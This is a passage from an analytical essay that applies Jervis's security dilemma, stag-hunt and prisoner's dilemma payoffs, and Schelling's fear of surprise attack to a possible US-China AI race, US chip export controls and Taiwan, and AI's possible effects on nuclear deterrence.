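Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two things. One is whether it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to protect one's own. This affects how long an arms race lasts. Suppose each country treats whatever the other builds as a threat, and defence has the advantage, so 50 cents of new forces can offset a dollar of the rival's. If one country spends an extra $10 billion, the other adds $5 billion, the first answers with $2.5 billion, and the race dies out after about $20 billion in all. If attack has the advantage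 and offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the replies grow to $15 billion, then $22.5 billion, until one country can't afford the next one. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a country that merely fears war has a reason to start it if attackers usually win.

The other variable is whether governments can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can reassure its neighbours by buying fortifications. An aggressor has to buy offensive weapons, which warns its neighbours, and governments can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. But many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive because they can't be used until enemy planes arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

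Together the two variables produce four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and crises tempt them to strike first | 2. The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often all be secure |
| **Arms can be told apart** | 3. Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | 4. Doubly stable |

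Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the second case. Europe before 1914 resembled the first, but largely because its leaders misunderstood their own weapons. They had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that attackers win quickly and easily, but trenches and machine guns had since given the defence an overwhelming advantage. If they had known this, Jervis argued, Europe would have been in the fourth case, and nobody would have gained by moving first in the summer of 1914. Leaders' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as its actual capabilities.

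Ordinary AI belongs in the top row. The same model can plan deliveries or an invasion, and a benign one will do whichever its owner asks. Neither the chips nor the code reveals the owner's plans. Katzke and Futerman agree that military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable. They add that armies and businesses will both use AI everywhere, so inspectors who looked closely enough to be sure a country was complying would also learn its military secrets.

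Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. That would move it to the bottom row. But they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to spot. Companies also now build enormous data centres for commercial models, so size alone doesn't identify a superintelligence project.

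It is less clear which column AI belongs in. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and cite the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that theorists have done little work on the question. For now, nuclear weapons keep the great powers in something like the right-hand column, because a state that attacks another can expect to be destroyed in return. AI would move them to the left-hand column if it weakened the threat of retaliation, or if leaders believed it had.

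Even if defence had the advantage over attack, a peaceful state could not prove its intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that every state would then have reason to buy defensive arms, so buying them would reveal little and reassurance would take large concessions. In Montgomery's account, states can reveal their motives safely only if offensive and defensive arms can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. General-purpose AI does not meet the first condition.

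### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Whether two governments can avoid a race depends partly on what each would do if it knew the other was holding back. In a trust dilemma, it would hold back too. Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if all of them stay at their posts, but each will run after a rabbit if he expects somebody else to. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second:

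| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let q be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4q to A, while racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is better only if

4q > q + 2, which means q > 2/3

So two governments that prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race if each is only 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back.

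Changing the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A should race even if it fully trusts B to hold back.

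Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A state that raced alone would risk war with its rivals, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so it should prefer that nobody build it. In their illustration, a state scores 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think even imperfect inspection could support a treaty.

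That low threshold depends on holding back alone being only slightly worse than mutual racing. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and a government that believes a decisive strategic advantage is possible has good reason to fear exploitation. If the payoff for holding back alone in our trust dilemma is −20 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 96 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. American officials disagreed about how dangerous it would be to hold back alone on the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought that the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a time, but supporters expected catastrophe.

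Benign AI makes a trust dilemma less likely. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. With obedient AI, the risk of losing control falls to zero, so any chance of a Chinese superintelligence would be enough reason to build. Only the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home could then make mutual restraint more attractive than racing alone.

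Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. Jervis adds that governments can break a large deal into small steps, so that nobody gains much by cheating on any one of them. But a race for a decisive advantage might happen only once, leaving no later round in which to punish cheating.

### How a race could end in war

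An arms race can remove the bargaining range by reducing the value of peace. In the earlier example, two equal states shared a prize worth 1, and fighting was worth 0.4 to each. Suppose that racing takes 0.15 from each of them and that a war would end the race. Peace now leaves 0.7 to divide, but each state needs at least 0.4 to accept it, so no split will satisfy both. They could restore the range by agreeing to stop racing, but only if each trusted the other to comply. This account answers Fearon's objection because it explains both why the two governments arm and why they fail to bargain.

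The argument is much weaker between nuclear powers. If each side would lose 0.9 from war, as in the earlier nuclear example, each would have to lose more than 0.9 from racing before war looked better. The argument could still apply if leaders expected the fighting to stay limited.

A race can also lead to the preventive war described above, if a state that can't keep up decides to attack. Katzke and Futerman think an American superintelligence project would face a dilemma, because the United States would lose its lead if China could steal the results, and China might use force if it couldn't. They consider three reasons China might not attack, and see a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. Washington might hide how close it was to success, but that would be hard because the facilities would be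 so large. Or China might still expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players respond to the situation the designers give them.

States that want safety may also seek it outside their borders. A country that depends on foreign supplies may try to control the places those supplies come from, or the territory around them, and it then has to protect each new possession. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that the "gateways of India" his generals wanted to guard kept moving further from India. If two states each think their safety depends on controlling the same place, an arms race between them turns into a territorial dispute.

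### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

Jervis's spiral model explains how peaceful states can become hostile by arming against each other. Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, since each side may be responding sensibly to what it sees. Poor empathy makes the spiral worse. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the NATO treaty threatened it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. He assumed the Soviet Union knew the United States was peaceful, so he took any Soviet objection as a sign of guilt.

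Supporters of deterrence worry about the opposite mistake. They think an aggressor stops only when it meets strength, and that restraint encourages it to ask for more. The 1930s are their best evidence. Jervis says the British were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they thought the First World War had begun. They adopted a policy that might have worked well with a frightened Germany, but it helped destroy Europe.

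The two views recommend opposite responses to the same weapons, and a government often can't tell from the weapons which response is right. An accurate AI adviser could correct a mistake like Acheson's by telling a government how its own programme looks from abroad, but it couldn't be certain what the rival's next leader will want.

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 gives each view some support. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. German leaders replied that Britain could use the Royal Navy to threaten their colonies and trade. Both sides were right, as the spiral model predicts. But Jervis also says that Germany's navy really was an instrument against Britain, and he blames much of the hostility on Germany's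 poor policy choices.

Britain stayed ahead in the naval race, and from about 1912 Germany gave priority to its army. The war then began on land, over a crisis in the Balkans. Mines, submarines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in harbour, so neither navy had a reason to strike first. But the naval race had already helped make enemies of two countries that Jervis calls natural allies in many respects. A race over AI could likewise help make enemies of two powers that then go to war over something else.

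### Computer chips and Taiwan

The clearest present example is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in October 2022. The controls have grown "in fits and starts", according to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, extended its licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement still applied wherever those subsidiaries were, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS's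 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) later relaxed the policy on Nvidia's H200 chip, so that officials would judge each proposed sale to China on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

In November 2026 the controls tightened again. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of an official performance measure. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

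BIS (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole that lets people use rented computers to get around existing limits on technology that could threaten American security. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had also protested a month earlier, when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes it as saying that China keeps AI safe and controllable.

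Ministries write such statements for the public, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear. But a cautious planner in Beijing could reach the same conclusion from American sources. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the controls are meant to limit China's ability to build frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. BIS now calls the restricted hardware "super intelligence" chips, although a threshold of about 760 H100s also covers much ordinary commercial work. Even if Washington wanted only to prevent a Chinese military breakthrough, its policy would look much like an attempt to hold back the Chinese economy. The controls therefore belong in Jervis's top row, where other states can't tell a defensive measure from an offensive one.

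American officials have a similar problem interpreting what Chinese companies do. American AI companies have accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that can't get enough chips has good commercial reasons to learn from a rival's model, but to officials in Washington this can look like a campaign to take away America's lead.

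Chinese developers still have less computing power than their American rivals. American officials may conclude from this that export controls work and should continue. But the gap also gives Chinese officials a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. The Americans may then treat that industry as a new threat.

So far, though, the replies have not grown with each round. The January change on H200 chips was a de-escalation. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that on the day the administration issued the November rule, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, for the third time that year. Trump also suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow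 up" in relations. China's commerce ministry also called for consultation when it made its threat. Both governments seem to value the wider relationship enough to restrain themselves for now.

Taiwan makes the dispute more dangerous because its factories make most of the disputed chips. Export controls reduce what China would lose if those factories stopped, because it already can't freely buy the best chips they make, while American companies still depend on them. If this lowered China's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.05 while the American cost stayed at 0.1, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.15. A Chinese government that feared losing the AI race might even see some benefit in shutting the factories down, since this would slow the United States more than China.

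This effect is probably small compared with everything else at stake. Chinese manufacturers still buy large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and China would lose far more than its chip supply in a war. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the AI race. Chips are unlikely to cause a crisis over the island, though they could make one harder to settle.

### The oil embargo of 1941

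Critics of the chip controls sometimes compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and American oil exports to Japan soon stopped. Japan had been buying roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Its leaders could see their reserves shrinking, and the Dutch East Indies had oil they could seize. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and moved into Southeast Asia.

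Jervis's account suggests that the episode was more than a blunder by either side. Fear for wartime supplies had already helped drive Japan into China and Southeast Asia, and the United States could not defend the Philippines without endangering Japan. The naval agreements of 1922 had eased this problem for a time. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, so each could defend itself more easily than it could attack the other. By 1941 Japan wanted Malaya and the East Indies, and American forces in the Philippines could have threatened the shipping route from there to Japan. Trade didn't prevent the war, although the United States had been Japan's most important trading partner.

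Like the oil embargo on Japan, the chip controls on China restrict something a rival great power badly wants, and the supply again lies in a nearby territory that the rival might try to take. But Japan's military was burning its oil, so the embargo gave Japan a date after which it could no longer fight. The controls only slow China's progress, because chips keep working for years. This difference would matter less if AI soon began to improve itself, because even a modest delay might then look permanent.

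A captured oilfield also produces oil once engineers have repaired it, whereas a captured Taiwanese chip factory would produce little without Dutch machines, foreign materials and the cooperation of its staff. Japan needed fuel for a war it was already fighting in China, which the United States was pressing it to end, while China today is at peace. China also makes some of its own AI chips and can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals that many foreign manufacturers need. Above all, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Japan's response to the embargo is a warning about how a rival may read economic pressure, but it gives little reason to expect China to attack Taiwan over chips.

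### Whether there is a race at all

Much of this reasoning assumes that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, but there is little evidence that it is. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were, at least in public, and they see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and gain from policies that favour racing. The US government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

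Some of this evidence is ambiguous. A government would not announce a secret project, though the size of the data centres would make one hard to hide. China's shortage of computing power might mean that its leaders don't want to race, or that American controls have kept them from doing so. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies are competing hard to build better models, but they have commercial reasons to do so, and their competition doesn't show that the state is pursuing a decisive advantage. On balance the evidence favours the sceptics for now, but that could change quickly.

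Talk of a race might change how likely each government thinks the other is to hold back. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to compete if the idea of a race takes hold. In the trust dilemma above, a Chinese government that saw a 75 per cent chance of American restraint would hold back. If speeches about winning the race lowered its estimate to 60 per cent, it would start racing, and Americans who had doubted that China was a competitor would then have proof that it was. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both governments would race anyway. The harm such talk does therefore depends on which game the two governments think they are playing.

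It can also narrow the choices that officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He did not consider what would happen if neither did.

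## Fear of losing the power to retaliate

Fear of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason to expect that great powers won't fight over AI, so a technology that weakened a country's ability to retaliate could be dangerous even if nobody built it to start a war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit this fear with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

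Second-strike capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, which may have little to do with how many a country owns. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain how governments protect their weapons. The United States spreads its warheads among underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, but the United States does not, because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its highways.

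These precautions limit what even a much stronger country can demand. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but that Russia's leaders can always raise the risk of nuclear war over matters they care about enough. An attacker could escape that threat only by destroying Russia's weapons all at once (strategists call this a "splendid first strike"), cutting its leaders off from their forces, or shooting down the missiles that survived, and AI might help with all three.

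### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a man who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

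Suppose that suffering a first strike would cost a country 100, that striking first would cost it 40 because the enemy would hit back with whatever it had left, and that peace costs nothing. Let p be the chance, in the leader's estimate, that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting then costs 100p on average, so the leader strikes if

100p > 40, which means p > 0.4

Now suppose AI helps the country find more of the enemy's missiles, so that fewer would survive to hit back, and the loss from striking first falls to 20. The leader now strikes once p passes 20 per cent. In a crisis where p is 30 per cent, the leader would have held back with the old technology but now strikes, despite being no more aggressive than before, because the AI has made a weapon work better.

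The enemy can make the same calculation. Its forces may not have changed, so it would still wait at a 30 per cent risk of attack. But if it knows that the other side's threshold has dropped to 20 per cent, it should expect an attack at any moment, and its estimate of the risk rises well above 40 per cent. One country's better sensors can therefore push the other into striking first. Accurate advisers might not help much, because the risk each must forecast depends on the other leader's decision, and that leader is making the same guess.

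When both sides have secure retaliatory forces, a leader has to be very sure of an attack before striking first. If striking first would do a country 95 per cent as much harm as being struck first, its leader has to be 95 per cent sure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) calls this first-strike stability. War is still possible, but two governments that want to avoid it will feel no pressure to strike, even in a crisis.

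In these examples, peace is still the best outcome for both sides. A large enough advantage from surprise would change that and close the bargaining range. Suppose a state that launched a surprise attack would have a 0.9 chance of winning the disputed prize, worth 1, and would lose only 0.1 in the fighting. Attacking first would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to either state, and no division of the prize gives both states 0.8. Suppose also that the victim would lose 0.9 in damage. With only a 0.1 chance of winning the prize, it could expect 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If each state is equally likely to be the attacker or the victim, each can expect 0, so both would be better off sharing the prize equally and getting 0.5 each. But neither can trust the other's promise not to strike, which makes this a commitment problem.

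### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other underwater. An attacker would also have to find all of them at the same time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from satellites that look for wakes. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez examined the main candidate technologies, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, improves detection. Sanchez considers even this improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile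 submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Meanwhile, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that the range at which submarines can be detected by sound is shrinking in most areas as the climate changes.

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. China and Russia keep theirs closer to home, in waters called bastions, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) argues that new sensors and underwater drones will do more to protect Chinese and Russian submarines than to expose them, because a navy can install and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. Stefanick expects all three countries' fleets to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

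In a conventional naval war, though, the United States would want to hunt Chinese attack submarines, and some of these would be in the bastions, near the missile submarines. Better sonar would help the US Navy find both kinds. Chinese commanders who saw American submarines enter a bastion could not be sure whether they were hunting attack submarines or missile submarines. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command said publicly that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered".

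China is also trying to detect American submarines. Horowitz's testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), describes a planned "Transparent Ocean" network that would use AI to combine data from seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. As of February 2026, China was still researching and building prototypes. Horowitz thinks a truly transparent ocean is unlikely, partly because communicating underwater is so hard, but sees a growing threat to American submarines near China. Erickson (2026) likewise finds China's submarine hunting "uneven but improving", and much weaker in the open Pacific.

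A Chinese defence study goes much further, expecting AI to let only one submarine in 20 escape, as Chen reported in 2025 in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. Asia Times quotes the engineer David Stupples, who expects transparent oceans by the mid-2030s, but also cites two analysts, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, who say China would need several layers of connected sensors to achieve the 5 per cent figure. It would presumably also need a great deal of data on what each target sounds like. The most pessimistic scientific assessment is an Australian one, *Transparent Oceans?* by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, which warned that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". The forecasts by Sanchez and Stefanick are more recent and more reassuring, but they assume that technology keeps improving at about its present pace.

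### Trucks, interceptors and command networks

Missile trucks are easier targets. Satellites and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can read, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training an AI. But a truck can keep moving after a satellite spots it. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile needs only 10 minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce the area further, as would an AI that predicted the truck's route.

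The launchers' owner can counter tracking cheaply. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. Lalwani also mentions netting over roads, dummy launchers and, in a war, attacks on the satellites. Horowitz notes that the attacker would have to follow every launcher in a large country at once, send the positions to its strike forces and then launch the attack. The trucks would have moved by the time the weapons arrived.

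Missile defence is further from working. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in under half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help the system tell real warheads from decoys, but a rival could corrupt the training data by running misleading missile tests.

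A weak missile defence could still frighten a rival, because the defence might only have to stop the missiles that survived a surprise attack. A system that can stop 20 missiles is nearly useless against a country that launches 300, but it could block the entire retaliation if a surprise attack had already destroyed 280 of them. So a government may object to a rival's missile shield even when its own engineers say the shield would fail against a full attack.

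The vulnerability of command networks is the hardest to judge, because governments keep the networks' weaknesses secret. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and AI would not enable a bomb to reach them. A cyberattack could delay orders or blind early-warning systems, and AI has become good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright but cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that AI could help to confuse or delay one.

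Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to fire if Britain no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after such an attack. Hacking into a nuclear network would also carry a serious risk, because even spying would look like the start of an attack if the victim noticed it.

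### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it is quite safe from invasion, and America's wealth and warheads have not stopped its weapons programme. Fearon reasons that if wealth has so little effect now, economic growth from AI won't let one nuclear power conquer another.

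He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker even if it cares less about the result. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the side that cares more about the result has an advantage.

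Suppose an island is worth 10 to A and 30 to B, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A gains 10 if it gets the island peacefully and loses 100 if war comes, so it will accept a risk of war up to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. B will accept up to 30/130, or about 23 per cent, so it wins the auction however good A's drones are. AI changes the result only if it reduces the losses from nuclear war itself. If a disarming strike or a missile shield cut A's loss from 100 to 20, A would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, more than B would. Auctions can also end in nuclear war. Fearon thinks the risk rises with how much both sides care, and he lists Taiwan among the places where they might care a great deal.

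AI would therefore have to enable either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon gives several reasons to doubt that it can. One is that an adversary can act at random. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose a route of attack, no computer can predict the route before the order goes out. Missiles that change course at random in flight are similarly hard for a defender to predict.

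Another is complexity. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned at the same moment. Imagine an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines and 100 trucks. If the chances are independent, it destroys them all with probability

0.99<sup>112</sup> ≈ 0.32

There is a 68 per cent chance that some of the enemy's weapons survive a first strike. If we assign any retaliation a harm of 100, striking first brings an expected harm of 68, and a leader would have to be 68 per cent sure of an enemy attack before striking first made sense. If the chance of destroying each target rises to 99.9 per cent, the expected harm falls to about 11, so small differences in reliability have a large effect.

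But nobody could tell 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a real nuclear arsenal. The operators of an air traffic system learn how often it fails because it handles flights every day. The planners of a disarming strike would have only simulations, built on assumptions about a secretive enemy. AI might make those simulations more accurate or only more convincing, and Fearon thinks it would be very difficult to tell which.

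The target would also respond, and could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and send orders in codes printed on paper. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Against a perfect missile shield, a government could take small bombs into the enemy's cities along drug-smuggling routes, or hide weapons on the seabed or in orbit. Fearon attributes Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances, partly to worry about American missile defence. He allows that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat most of these measures, though such an AI might be a bigger problem than nuclear weapons.

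The list is persuasive evidence that retaliation would remain possible in some form, but it is less reassuring about the prospects for peace. For example, a bomb hidden in a foreign city would preserve a country's ability to retaliate only until the police found it.

### Why more sensors may not be enough

Fearon's point about complexity draws on Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty*, a book about AI and nuclear war. Generals have promised before that computers would let them see everything on the battlefield. Geist argues that the promise fails because of problems that faster computers won't solve. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) describes two of these problems.

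The first is bad information. A sensor may be faulty, or the enemy may have planted what the sensor detects. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs some theory of how the enemy deceives people, and can't get one from more reports by the same unreliable sources.

The second concerns sensor fusion, which means combining many readings into one consistent picture. If satellites spot 100 vehicles, each of which might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations. A good program doesn't check them one at a time, but each new reading has to fit with the others, and in the worst cases the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. The program must also finish before the launchers move.

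Lin, who admires the book, points out that this result covers only the worst cases. Typical cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less work. Such theoretical limits also often depend on unproved conjectures, so they are less firm than limits set by physics. An approximate picture would be good enough for most military purposes, but it may not be for a disarming strike, because it could leave out a submarine that could retaliate. The enemy also controls how its forces behave and will try to create the hard cases. Insight Turkey describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to deceive in this way with false signals, fake images and an overload of information.

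### The case that better tracking weakens deterrence

Other specialists take the threat more seriously. Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who warns that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, could expose even mobile missiles and submarines. Lin also quotes the scholar James Johnson, who expects AI to make the hunt for mobile weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

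Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. AI that does most of the engineering could cut military costs to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, but only for the country that has it. If that country's interceptors fell to $100,000 each, a hundredth of the old price, it could buy ten for the price of one of its rival's missiles.

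The leading country could use the savings to build everything at once. Pimpale imagines radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, satellites with lasers that can detect objects 200 metres down in clear weather, underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. That might cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and lessen the moral horror that has restrained leaders.

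Sanchez's findings also cover satellites, so they count against the submarine part of this plan. The cost argument is harder to dismiss. Fearon and Geist expect the threatened country to respond, but a country that can't keep up might not be able to afford to. Many of the possible responses are cheap, though, and dummy trucks, nets over roads and smuggled bombs don't need advanced AI.

Much depends on how quickly the other side can adjust. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could track them fairly well as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy never came close to tracking the whole nuclear force. A very fast advance in AI might give one country a larger lead before its rival could adjust, and Lalwani accepts that this could change the conclusion. Even then, the leading country would need years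 to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rival would see the launches. That would give the rival time to hide its weapons better, or a reason to start a preventive war.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders think it can do. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear forces. They write that worries about a first strike, even if unfounded, might make governments "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

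In Schelling's problem, a leader has to guess both the chance of an enemy attack and the losses from striking first. In the example with 112 targets, a leader who trusted an overconfident AI system might put those losses at 20 when they were really 68, and would then attack in a crisis when waiting would have been better. A leader who wrongly thought that a rival had found their own country's submarines would overestimate the chance of attack. Either mistake could start a war over a capability that doesn't exist.

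The Chinese submarine study could have this effect. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) suggests that the study's claim to detect 95 per cent of submarines may be psychological warfare, and RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* notes that publications sympathetic to Beijing regularly promote unverified breakthroughs. China might hope the claim will keep American submarines away. But the US Navy can't easily disprove it, because a crew that was being followed silently would report the same thing as a crew that wasn't being followed.

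Doubt about whether a first strike would work can deter the attacker without reassuring the target. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A sensible president would hesitate to risk the country on that claim. Fearon adds that fear of hidden cyberattacks should make any leader less confident that a complicated operation will work, which he calls a mild force for peace. But even a 10 per cent chance that the system works is enough to alarm the target, though it is far too low for the attacker to gamble on. The target also has to worry that the attacker might be reckless enough to strike anyway.

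Horowitz expects that people will tend to overrate a technology when it is new and may later distrust it once it has become reliable. The early period is more dangerous for deterrence, because leaders may then believe the technology makes a disarming strike possible when it doesn't.

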